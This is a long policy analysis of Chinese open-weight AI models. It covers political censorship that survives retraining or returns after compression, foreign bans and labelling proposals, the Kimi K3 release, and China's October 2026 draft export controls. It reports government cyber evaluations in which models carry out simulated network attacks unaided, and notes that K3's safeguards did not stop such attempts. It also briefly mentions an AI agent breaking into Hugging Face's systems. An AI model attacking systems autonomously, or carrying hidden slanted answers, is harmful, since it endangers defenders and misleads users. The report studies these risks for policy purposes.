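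Developers who build on these models often keep the political content without meaning to. Abeja's model answered a Japanese question about Xinjiang in Chinese, and in one attempt the answer described the model as Alibaba's work and inclined to support the Chinese government's position. NurAI gave balanced information when researchers asked in English about the history of Taiwan as "its own country". When they misspelled "its" as "it's", it answered that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. Zetrix's further training seems to have changed the answers to questions it anticipated and left others unchanged.

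None of the retrained or "uncensored" models in the study had lost all of the official guidance. Removing it takes money and a detailed knowledge of Chinese politics, and most developers have little reason to make the effort. Compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save space, can even bring the guidance back. Colville and colleagues cite cases in which models that foreign developers had retrained began to censor again after being compressed.

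The study is good evidence that political content can survive retraining, but it does not show how often this happens. The researchers published no rates and did not put the same questions to a set of American models. Three attempts can also easily miss an occasional problem. If a model gives the official answer a fifth of the time, the chance that all three attempts miss it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

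In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The department also promotes American AI, so it had an interest in the result, but the finding agrees with what the China Media Project saw. American chatbots can also repeat foreign propaganda. Colville and colleagues cite a study of four common chatbots in which a fifth of the answers about Ukraine contained material from Russian state-linked sources.

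Once the weights are public, other governments and companies can add their own political content. Indian companies built models on DeepSeek that refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. A model that a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen2.5 would not discuss abuses in prisons the Emirates had run in Yemen. Beijing may be pleased that other states find its models easy to adapt for censorship, but it has no control over what they censor. An Indian company could just as easily train a Chinese model to support India's side in its border dispute with China.

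### Bans, labels and liability

The best-known foreign restrictions apply to DeepSeek's app and hosted service. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app in January 2025, and Australia and Taiwan soon barred government bodies from using DeepSeek. Their main concern was that personal and official data would reach China. A company that runs the weights on its own machines does not send its data to DeepSeek, so that concern mostly does not apply to open models.

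Washington has considered measures aimed at the Chinese models themselves but has not settled on any. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the administration discussed an order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also considered putting developers on its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Two security bodies considered officially warning against using the models. Cheung and Wang note that by July 2026 the debate had shifted to banning open-weight models by country of origin or requiring labels that name the country. But the White House's framework for reviewing powerful models before release did not cover open models, and Axios judged in August that its approach to Chinese ones was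 far from resolved.

A ban on Chinese models would hurt American developers. According to The AI Wire, most American releases with more than 100 billion weights are built on Chinese models. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the leading closed models refused to analyse the attack code, so the company's staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on their own servers. A ban could stop large cloud companies from offering Chinese models, but it would be hard to enforce against someone who already had the files and had renamed them.

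To address the renaming, Colville and colleagues want the European Union to amend its AI Act so that anyone who offers an AI product has to disclose which model it is based on. They argue that under the present Act, a company that substantially retrains a model takes on the heavier duties of a developer, which discourages the retraining that might remove political content. Disclosure would cost little and would help a school or ministry decide what to test. But they still would not know which answers to distrust, and many users who choose a model on price might ignore the disclosure.

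### Soft power, dependence and the frontier

High adoption does not by itself make users dependent, as developers have quickly left popular open models before. Meta's Llama models accounted for 44% of new derivatives in August 2024 and 11% in February 2026. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's share of OpenRouter traffic to the leading open models fell from 37% to nothing in a year. Developers left an American default for a Chinese one once they found something better, and they could do the same to Qwen. Lindy's move from Claude to DeepSeek suggests that even a company with a lot of traffic can switch within weeks. Rai reports that Meta and Nvidia have also released new open models to compete.

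Cloud services create stronger ties. Alibaba distributes Qwen to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa through its cloud platform, and in 2025 it opened data centres in Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand, South Korea and Mexico. A customer whose data, software and staff training all depend on that platform would find it expensive to leave. Kotasthane and colleagues see a similar danger for India and advise it to use both American and Chinese technology so that neither becomes indispensable. But open weights make it easier to leave Alibaba's platform, because the customer can move the same model to another host. The head of a Nigerian startup that builds on DeepSeek told Bloomberg that Chinese open models help keep data under local control, which made openness attractive as a way to depend less on foreigners.

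A state that wanted leverage over foreign users would do better with closed models. In the summer of 2026 the US government briefly stopped Anthropic from offering its Fable 5 model overseas, and foreign customers lost access. Beijing could withhold later versions of Qwen, but it could not cut off anyone who had already downloaded the model.

China therefore gains mostly soft power from open weights. Developers think well of Chinese companies, poorer countries get useful technology that American companies charge more for, and Chinese diplomats can take some of the credit. The models' political content adds a little to this influence, mainly when people ask about China, but it also gives foreign governments a reason to distrust the models. Real dependence on China is limited to places where Chinese organisations supply much more than the weights.

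None of these benefits requires China to publish its strongest models, and even on OpenRouter the most used Chinese models are DeepSeek's cheaper Flash versions. Foreign adoption is therefore very weak evidence against the exclusive-control view, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Diplomacy could still make it harder for China to restrict access later. Xi promised in November 2025 that China would expand its open-source cooperation with other countries. Officials were nonetheless discussing limits on foreign access with companies by the following summer, so Colville and colleagues went too far in concluding that the promise made a reversal "unthinkable". But governments that joined WAICO in the hope of getting Chinese models would notice if China stopped releasing them. China could reduce the effect on them by continuing to publish smaller models for everyone and giving friendly governments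 supervised access to the strongest ones. It would then have more leverage over those governments than it has now, because it could take the access away.

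## Kimi K3 and the debate over curbs in summer 2026

In June and July 2026, officials of China's Ministry of Commerce discussed with leading AI companies whether to limit foreign access to the country's best models. On 27 July, apparently before those talks had concluded, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which came close to the strongest American models on general sale. The talks suggest that the state was preparing to keep its best AI at home, although the release suggests it was content to let it go. Most of what is known about the talks comes from unnamed sources, while the release and the official reaction to it are on record.

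### What the unnamed sources said

Reuters first reported the talks on 7 July, in a story The Straits Times carried as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Three people familiar with the discussions said officials had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over the previous month to discuss restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including some not yet released. The Commerce Ministry led the meetings, and officials from the planning agency attended.

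Some details come from fewer sources. Two of the sources said the limits under discussion covered both closed and more open models. Only one said officials had discussed restricting who may fund AI startups and making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law. Two said the scope was still undecided and the limits might apply only to future models. The ministry, the planning agency and the three companies did not respond to Reuters.

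On 21 July, the Financial Times reported more details of how the limits might work. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), officials were considering whether to stop foreigners from downloading the weights of the most advanced models while still letting them use those models online. They were also considering limits on sending training data abroad and on letting foreign manufacturers such as TSMC make advanced chips from Chinese designs. Companies reportedly warned officials that tighter controls would slow innovation and hurt Chinese AI abroad. The Financial Times relied on two people involved in the discussions, and Reuters could not verify its report, according to Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs*.

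The two reports agree on the ministry, the companies and the subject, though they may share a source. Stronger evidence came in October, when the commerce and science ministries proposed changes to the export catalogue, as the Financial Times had said they might. The meetings therefore almost certainly took place, but the remark about the national security law still rests on one person's account.

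Some later accounts went further than the original reporting. The Wire China lists a ban on public release among the options discussed at the ministry's meetings, but Reuters took that idea from a May roundtable of legal experts and offered it only as a hint of what rules might look like. The practical difference may be small. A ban on foreign downloads would in effect end open release for the models it covered, because nobody can reliably keep foreigners from copying a file on the open internet.

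### Mythos, Washington's order and an older worry

Two of the Reuters sources said that the Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had announced in April 2026. Chinese officials feared that Washington might use it against China. Mythos could find and exploit software weaknesses on its own, and Anthropic at first gave it only to organisations it trusted, so that they could repair their systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a preview version on a simulated attack on a company network. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blog summary of the results, reports that it was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

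Mythos is relevant to the debate because it gave officials an idea of what a Chinese model might soon be able to do. Limits on Chinese exports would not protect China from Mythos itself, which is American. *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, who thought that China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find such models too dangerous to release. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, argued instead that China needs a Mythos of its own. His company sells security products to the government, so he stands to gain from the alarm. His argument also favors restriction, since a government with such a tool would have little reason to give it to its opponents.

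On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, its most advanced models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. After Anthropic added safeguards, Washington lifted the controls on Fable, the version for the general public. In early July only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the order rested on a rule against exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The firm considers it novel for the department to claim jurisdiction over an AI model in this way and to treat access to the model as an export.

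No report quotes a Chinese official citing the order as a reason for the talks. The dates are consistent with a link, and the order set a precedent that Beijing could use. But the Chinese proposal was narrower, if the Financial Times described it correctly. Washington had cut off online access to models whose weights Anthropic had never published. Beijing was considering letting foreigners use Chinese models online without obtaining the weights, so Chinese companies could keep foreign customers and still be able to refuse them service.

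Chinese specialists were concerned about the misuse of open models well before Mythos. In September 2025 two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The framework's contributors, who included Alibaba and Huawei, warned that flaws in a published model can spread to every model built on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. For the first problem they proposed only stronger assessments of how flaws spread. They also advised developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training data.

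The framework sorts AI risks into five grades, from low to extremely serious, according to how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary for European standards bodies, adds that work on national standards for grading was already under way. None of this binds companies, and Sheehan and Singer judged at the time that China gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice. But the framework shows that the regulator had identified open weights as a source of danger nine months before the ministry's meetings, so American events cannot fully explain the meetings.

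### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July through its own services and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's page *Kimi K3*. They are divided among hundreds of specialised parts, and the model uses only a few parts at a time, so about 104 billion weights are active for each token. The files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), far more than an ordinary computer can run.

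In Moonshot's own comparison, K3 scored 42.0 on a test of very long programming tasks, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 39.0 and Claude Fable 5 at 35.0. Fable's score may be too low, because a fallback replaced it on 35% of the tasks. On a test of research-level physics, K3 scored 23.4, behind Fable's 28.6 and Sol's 32.3. These results put K3 close to the best publicly available models, but it was still some distance behind the best that existed, such as Mythos, which the comparison leaves out.

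Late on 27 July Moonshot published K3's weights, a technical report and three pieces of software it had used to train the model. *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3* ("Moonshot open-sources the full Kimi K3 stack"; 李, 2026) reports that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud announced on the first day that their chips could run K3. Getting the model to run on their chips would have taken preparation, so both companies probably had it before the release. Alibaba had also taken part in the ministry's talks.

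Moonshot said that open weights make advanced AI easier to obtain and give users more control over their data. A person with knowledge of the company's plans told 李 that it would start talks in August on its last funding round before a stock market listing, at a target valuation of $50 billion. Webster mentions that Moonshot also wanted a share of the revenue from other companies that host the model. The same commercial motives explain Alibaba's releases, and companies can act on them without encouragement from officials.

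The state had good reason to pay attention, because K3 was already the subject of a diplomatic quarrel. Lawfare quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accusing Moonshot of "large scale distillation against U.S. models", meaning that it had trained K3 on their outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on the day Moonshot released the weights, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The spokesperson denied there was any evidence for the accusation and praised Chinese companies' success in front-end coding, where K3 had just topped a well-known ranking. The spokesperson also cited nearly 200 American startups that had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models.

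So the ministry that was considering limits on foreign downloads also cited foreign demand for open Chinese models to argue against sanctions. The ministry can defend a company against a foreign government and still want a say in what that company exports. The next day 北京日报 (Beijing Daily), the capital's Party newspaper, ran *月之暗面正式开源Kimi K3，人人都可下载部署* (2026) ("Moonshot officially open-sources Kimi K3, and anyone can download and deploy it"), which quoted the company. Officials plainly knew about the release and had eleven days' notice to stop it.

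### How well the models could hack

The hacking ability of Chinese open models is better documented than the thinking of Chinese officials. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a leading closed model from five months earlier.

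AISI also tested the models on the simulated network attack it had used for Mythos, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older, at roughly half the cost per run. From both kinds of test, AISI concluded that the leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautioned that the results did not show whether open models would soon repeat the large jump Mythos made in April.

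On 23 July, four days before the weights came out, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test they gave the model 41 known vulnerabilities in a component of the Chrome browser and measured how far it got towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can take over the target. The best models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

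They also ran K3 on the simulated network. The table sets the result beside those of other models on the same exercise.

| Model | Released or announced | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full completions in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Leading American models at the time of K3's test | – | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

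K3 completed about as many steps on average as an American model released five months earlier. With only ten runs, however, luck matters. A model that succeeds three times in ten, as Mythos Preview did, would succeed at most once in about 15% of ten-run trials. The number of successes alone therefore does not clearly separate K3 from Mythos Preview, which had alarmed Beijing in the spring, although K3's lower average step count suggests that it was weaker. The evidence that K3 trailed the leading models of July is much stronger, because a model with a 60% success rate would do as badly as K3 less than 0.2% of the time.

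The simulated network had no defenders, and the models paid no penalty for setting off alarms, so a success there does not mean that K3 could break into a well-guarded company. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. They had also switched off some of the American models' protections, which are on in the public versions, so an ordinary criminal might have found K3 more useful than the table suggests. (In October Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).)

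K3 gave the US government no new capability in this field, but it did help criminals and countries without a strong model of their own, some of whom might attack Chinese targets. It also helped Chinese defenders, who could not get Mythos, though Moonshot could have given them K3 privately.

### Tiers and a list of forbidden models

Chinese legal scholars were meanwhile looking for rules that would allow most releases and stop the dangerous ones. In May the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, held the roundtable that Reuters later mentioned. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal made there by Chen Bing of Nankai University, which would divide open-source technology into three tiers:

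- Developers of basic and general-purpose technology would only have to file with a regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and come under export controls.
- Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay unpublished, or its developers could open it only within a strictly controlled scope.

K3 would probably have belonged in the middle tier, so Moonshot might still have published it after a review. The effect of the tiers depends mostly on where officials draw the line between "frontier" and "core", since they could count every leading model as core, or none, depending on how cautious they are.

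Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models that developers may never publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Taken literally, the computer-systems criterion would have barred K3, GLM-5.2 and most other strong programming models, because a model that repairs software well can also find its faults. Huang presumably has a more serious level of danger in mind, but a usable rule would have to specify it.

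The Wire China points out that without reliable measures of dangerous capabilities, officials will misjudge some models, and that a model they wrongly clear will spread around the world. Sheehan and Singer found in 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind America's. The British and American testers had years of results to compare K3 with. Nothing public shows that Chinese officials had an equivalent assessment of their own when the weights came out, although they could have read the British and American one.

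Cheung and Wang name several prominent scholars who favour tiers, including Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the drafting of a model AI law. That law is independent research that the legislature did not request. A national research fund supported Huang's work, but such a grant does not make a proposal government policy. The court published a summary of the roundtable in an official journal, but the Commerce Ministry administers export controls.

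By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the logic of tiers to a general audience. State media would be unlikely to have promoted the idea if the leadership had rejected it. The account may have been preparing the public for new rules or reassuring people that openness and security were compatible. By the time K3 came out, the idea of treating some models differently was being discussed outside law journals.

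### Why officials let K3 go ahead

One explanation is that officials approved of the release. Xi had praised open source ten days earlier, the Commerce Ministry had defended Chinese developers, and a Party newspaper had reported the news favourably. But none of them said the state wanted Moonshot to publish these particular weights. The ministry was answering a threat of sanctions, and it would probably have defended a closed model in similar terms. Officials very likely approved in the weak sense that they were pleased with a Chinese success, but there is no evidence that they had asked for the release.

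A more specific explanation is that they judged the risk low because stronger American models already existed. The test results support that judgement, at least for the United States. Webster adds that China benefits from following a few months behind, since any extraordinary danger would probably appear in America first, giving Beijing time to block the next release. He also doubts that a slightly better model makes much difference to an attacker, who also needs skill and computing power. And he notes that China was already very vulnerable to foreign espionage and sabotage.

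His argument is weaker for less capable attackers. Skilled groups had alternatives to K3, but an unskilled one might gain a lot from a cheap model that carries out many steps by itself. The few months' delay helps only if officials notice the danger and act before a Chinese company publishes something equivalent. They would have little time to do so, because models take one or two months to go from launch to widespread use.

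It is also possible that officials were uneasy about K3 but had no rules ready. The reports fit this well, since in July the ministry was still asking companies for their views, and its limits might have covered only future models. But the lack of rules cannot be the whole explanation, because officials had informal ways to stop K3. Moonshot was about to seek investors and a stock market listing, so it would have found a quiet request hard to ignore.

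The most likely explanation combines the last two: officials did not think K3 dangerous enough for an emergency intervention, and they had not yet decided where to set a general limit. Intervening would also have been embarrassing so soon after Xi's speech, and it might have looked like a concession to the American threats. Because officials had these political reasons not to intervene, the release is slightly weaker evidence of how they viewed the model itself.

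The talks are evidence that the state wants exclusive control, and the release is evidence against it. Some invented probabilities show how the two could cancel out. Suppose a state that wants exclusive control would hold such talks with probability 0.8, and a state with other aims would do so with probability 0.6, since Washington also restricted its best models on security grounds. The likelihood ratio is about 1.33. Suppose also that after the talks the first state would still allow K3 with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.8, a ratio of 0.75. An observer who began by thinking exclusive control was 50% likely to be the aim would move to 57% after hearing only about the talks, move to 43% after hearing only about the release, and stay at 50% after hearing about both.

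## The October 2026 draft export controls

When Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, Chinese officials were still discussing which models, if any, companies should keep from foreigners. Their first public answer came on 16 October in Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the export catalogue. The Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine (商务部, 2026). Under the draft, a company would need an export licence to publish the weights of a very large new model, but the Commerce Ministry promises to grant it almost as soon as the company applies. The wording can be read either as a privilege for open source or as a permit requirement that lets officials refuse later.

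### What the ministries would prohibit or restrict

Companies may not export technologies that the catalogue lists as prohibited, and they need a licence to export those it lists as restricted. The ministries would prohibit 14 of the 40 new items and restrict 26. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson explained the plan the same day in answers that CCTV News (2026) published in full. The spokesperson said the revision was routine and targeted no particular country, but also said that some AI technologies could endanger national security if hostile groups obtained them.

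The technical limits are in an annex, and Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through them item by item. Two Chinese articles give the same main figures for large models, including a much-reported limit of 10²⁶ training operations. One is 荣智慧's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No escape now: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world", 2026), in the magazine 南风窗. The other is *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* ("What the 'Chinese AI ban' is about", 2026), by Yuyuan Tantian, the commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster.

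| Technology | Status in the draft | What brings it under control |
|---|---|---|
| Large models trained on "core data" | Prohibited | The training data, whatever the model's size |
| Large models trained on "important data" | Restricted | The training data, whatever the model's size |
| The largest or strongest models | Restricted | Any one of: 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a world top-ten ranking |
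| Advanced AI agents | Restricted | For example, plans of 20 steps or more, or 60 agents working at once |
| Advanced agents mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure | Prohibited | The intended use |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited | The function |
| AI that helps find software vulnerabilities | Restricted | The function |
| AI chip design | Restricted | For example, designs for 14-nanometre manufacturing or better |
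| Technology for large computing clusters | Restricted | Clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

China's Data Security Law of 2021 defines "core data" as data that bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. "Important data" is a broader and less sensitive class. A developer that trained only on public web pages, books and code would not normally have core data, though outsiders could rarely check this.

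The Chinese wording that Token Runner reproduces would prohibit exporting models trained on core data. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also describes the item that way, but it quotes a researcher, Zhao Qiuyan, as saying that "core large models" would be prohibited and "important large models" restricted. Zhao's phrase suggests a much broader prohibition, under which officials could forbid the export of any leading model by calling it core.

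The limits on size and strength affect open-weight developers more. A model has to meet only one of the three, and the limit on training operations is probably the least important for now. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is 6 times the number of active weights times the number of tokens in the training data. Kimi K3 has about 104 billion active weights, so it would reach the limit only with

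10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or 160 trillion. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion for Qwen3. K3 was probably well below the limit, but its 2.8 trillion weights would have put it over the limit on size.

A developer could avoid the size limit by keeping a model to 1.9 trillion weights, but the model might still be restricted because of its ranking. The annex restricts any model in the world top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. A model could therefore need a licence at launch but not six months later, if ten better models existed by then. The spokesperson also promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue.

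A company may find it hard to know whether its model qualifies, because different evaluations produce different rankings and an unreleased model has no public ranking. Moonshot sold access to K3 for eleven days before publishing the weights, which gave testers time to rank it, but a company that released access and weights together would have to guess. Yuyuan Tantian, which spoke to two Dacheng lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft, reports that companies now care more about whether clearer practical guidance will follow.

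The journalist 荣智慧 applied the limits to particular models. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion weights. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The ministry named no models, so these are 荣智慧's own judgements, and Token Runner could not confirm which models the draft would cover.

The limits for agents could extend the controls to smaller models. According to 荣智慧, a system qualifies if it can break a task into at least 20 steps, coordinate at least 60 agents at once, or choose correctly among at least 200 outside tools, with a minimum success rate for each. Chinese developers train their published models to do such things. Officials could require a licence for a model with far fewer than 2 trillion parameters if they counted its weights as agent technology, but not if they counted only the software around it.

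### Routes abroad

The spokesperson said the export rules apply only when restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer can use a restricted model through an API without a licence because they never receive the weights. Apps, websites, online software services and lightweight versions that run on a user's own device also need no licence.

Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export. A Chinese company can get an automatic licence if the servers are part of its own cloud, where officials consider the risk fairly controllable. If the servers belong to a foreign customer, the company will generally need an ordinary licence, which officials can refuse.

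Technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt, but new releases are not. Some early summaries blurred this difference. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) ("China restricts or prohibits the export of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power") correctly separated past releases, which need no licence, from future ones, which qualify for an automatic licence. The spokesperson said this licence would "basically" let companies export as soon as they reported. The spokesperson's answers do not define open source, so it is unclear whether a release under a licence with commercial conditions, such as Qwen3.8-Max's, would count.

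The table applies these rules to three models. It assumes that the new one has 2.8 trillion weights, like K3, and that its developer did not train it on core or important data.

| Route abroad | Kimi K3, already published | A new model of 2.8 trillion parameters | A model trained on core data |
|---|---|---|---|
| API, app or website | No licence | No licence | Unclear |
| Publishing the weights | Already public | Automatic licence | Prohibited |
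| The developer's own cloud abroad | No licence | Automatic licence | Prohibited |
| A foreign customer's servers | No licence | Ordinary licence | Prohibited |
| Selling unpublished technology behind the model | Ordinary licence if restricted | Ordinary licence if restricted | Prohibited if it includes the model |

The exemption covers what Moonshot published for K3, including the weights and the technical report, but an improved version would be a new export. The model trained on core data could not leave China in any form. Foreigners might not be able to use it online either, because the spokesperson mentioned only restricted models when exempting APIs.

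The rules have a gap for models trained on important data. The draft restricts these models at any size, but the spokesperson offered automatic licences for open-source releases of AI technology without excluding such models. Officials would presumably want to review one before a company publishes it, so either the final rules will say more or the automatic licence will involve more checking than its name implies.

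The second model shows how strongly the draft favours publication. If a Brazilian bank wants to run the model on its own machines, the developer needs an ordinary licence to keep the weights private and install them only at the bank. It gets an automatic licence if it publishes them for everyone, including the American armed forces. A government that mainly feared foreign possession of such weights would have put the stricter requirement on publication.

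The ministries seem more concerned about Chinese technology coming under exclusive foreign ownership. 荣智慧 connects the draft to Manus, an AI agent whose developer moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy the company that December for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's planning agency prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. Such a sale takes technology away from China, whereas Chinese companies can still use technology that is released publicly. The trade scholar Cui Fan told Global Times that the catalogue could keep others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies.

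The draft is also milder than the options officials reportedly discussed in July, which included stopping foreign downloads and limiting the manufacture of Chinese chip designs abroad. Automatic licences would now be available for having chips made abroad, for joint research that uses foreign resources, and for Chinese companies' own computing centres in other countries. According to Yuyuan Tantian, officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies, and the two lawyers saw many of the companies' suggestions in the published version. Yuyuan Tantian is close to the state and has reason to present the ministries as responsive, but the draft does contain concessions that companies would have wanted.

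Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get "more convenience and support" for exports that serve training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. This would matter most if a member government wanted to run a closed Chinese model on its own servers, because Chinese officials could approve that export while refusing it to a non-member.

### The registration duty and its first users

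The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register on the Commerce Ministry's online system before they export any technology listed in the annex. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. It applies when a company transfers ownership of technology abroad, licenses Chinese technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can also require registration in other cases by notice.

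The company decides for itself whether its technology is covered. It then reports the exporter, recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. These requirements suit a sale to a known buyer better than an upload to Hugging Face, where the developer does not know who will download the model and charges nothing.

*China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (China Money Network, 2026) cites two outside specialists on the duty's scope. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics stressed that the duty applied immediately, even to exports already in progress, but that export control usually does not mean an export ban. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, said it also covers cross-border investments and company deals that people would not normally call technology exports.

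On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. The process took no more than six days. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes this as a new approval, but as Token Runner notes, registration is not a licence. The announcement does not provide for the ministry to accept or reject a filing.

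MiniMax confirmed its registration in a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day. 第一财经's *MINIMAX* (2026), a news flash from the business outlet Yicai, adds that the registration covered several models, some recently released and others expected. The notice is better evidence than a commentary account, since a listed company can be punished for misleading investors. Yuyuan Tantian is the only source for DeepSeek's registration.

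MiniMax registered models it had already released, which is odd because public technology is exempt. It may have needed to cover commercial licences that it was still negotiating, or it may simply have been cautious, since filing is easier than dealing with an offended regulator. Its filings for unreleased models are more important for judging the state's intentions, because they gave the ministry advance notice of what MiniMax planned to publish, and no report suggests that anyone objected.

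Advance notice makes later releases slightly better evidence of what the state wants. Suppose there is an even chance that officials fail to notice a release in time to stop it. An unnoticed release happens whatever their aims are. If they do notice, suppose, as in the first worked example, that a state seeking exclusive control allows the release with probability 0.7 and a state with other aims with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is

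(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.85 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.89,

which lowers a 50% belief in exclusive control to about 47%. If the company has registered, officials cannot have missed the release. The ratio is then 0.78, and the belief falls to about 44%. The difference matters mostly for less prominent developers, because officials were already watching companies such as Moonshot.

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. On 28 October, Token Runner found neither a final catalogue nor an amended draft on the ministry's pages, and the announcement sets no date for the final version. The registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Automatic licences are only a proposal until then, so the quick registrations in October do not show how quickly officials would grant licences.

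### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, a week after the announcement, and its weights became public on 4 November. The model was a real test of the interim arrangement because it was strong and potentially dangerous. On 3 December it led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Moonshot had tried to make the model less useful to attackers by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the 57.5-point increase that would otherwise have occurred. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general programming skill,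 which Moonshot could not remove without spoiling the product.

There is no sign that officials ordered the change. Moonshot presented it as a way to limit misuse. Training a large model takes months, so the company had probably chosen the data before the ministries published their draft. It could still have known the ministries' concerns, because they had consulted leading companies before publication. Moonshot also had commercial reasons to be careful, since it had foreign customers to reassure and planned to list on the stock market in early 2027.

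Given its abilities, K3.1 Pro probably met at least one of the limits in the annex, which would mean Moonshot had to register before publishing the weights. Yuyuan Tantian did not name the company among those that had registered by 22 October, but K3.1 Pro was not out yet. If Moonshot did register, officials had formal notice of a model far better at hacking than K3 and let the company release it. If it did not, they apparently chose not to enforce their new rule against one of the country's best-known developers. Either would suggest that officials did not regard the release as an emergency.

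K3.1 Pro also illustrates a problem in the draft, which would restrict AI that helps find software vulnerabilities but prohibit AI that generates and mutates malicious code. A strong programming model can do some of both. The spokesperson justified the prohibition by citing the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, so officials probably have specialised attack tools in mind. But without changing the rules on open source, they could also apply the prohibition to a general model that scored very well on hacking tests, and its developer could then not publish it under any licence.

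### The American rule of January 2025
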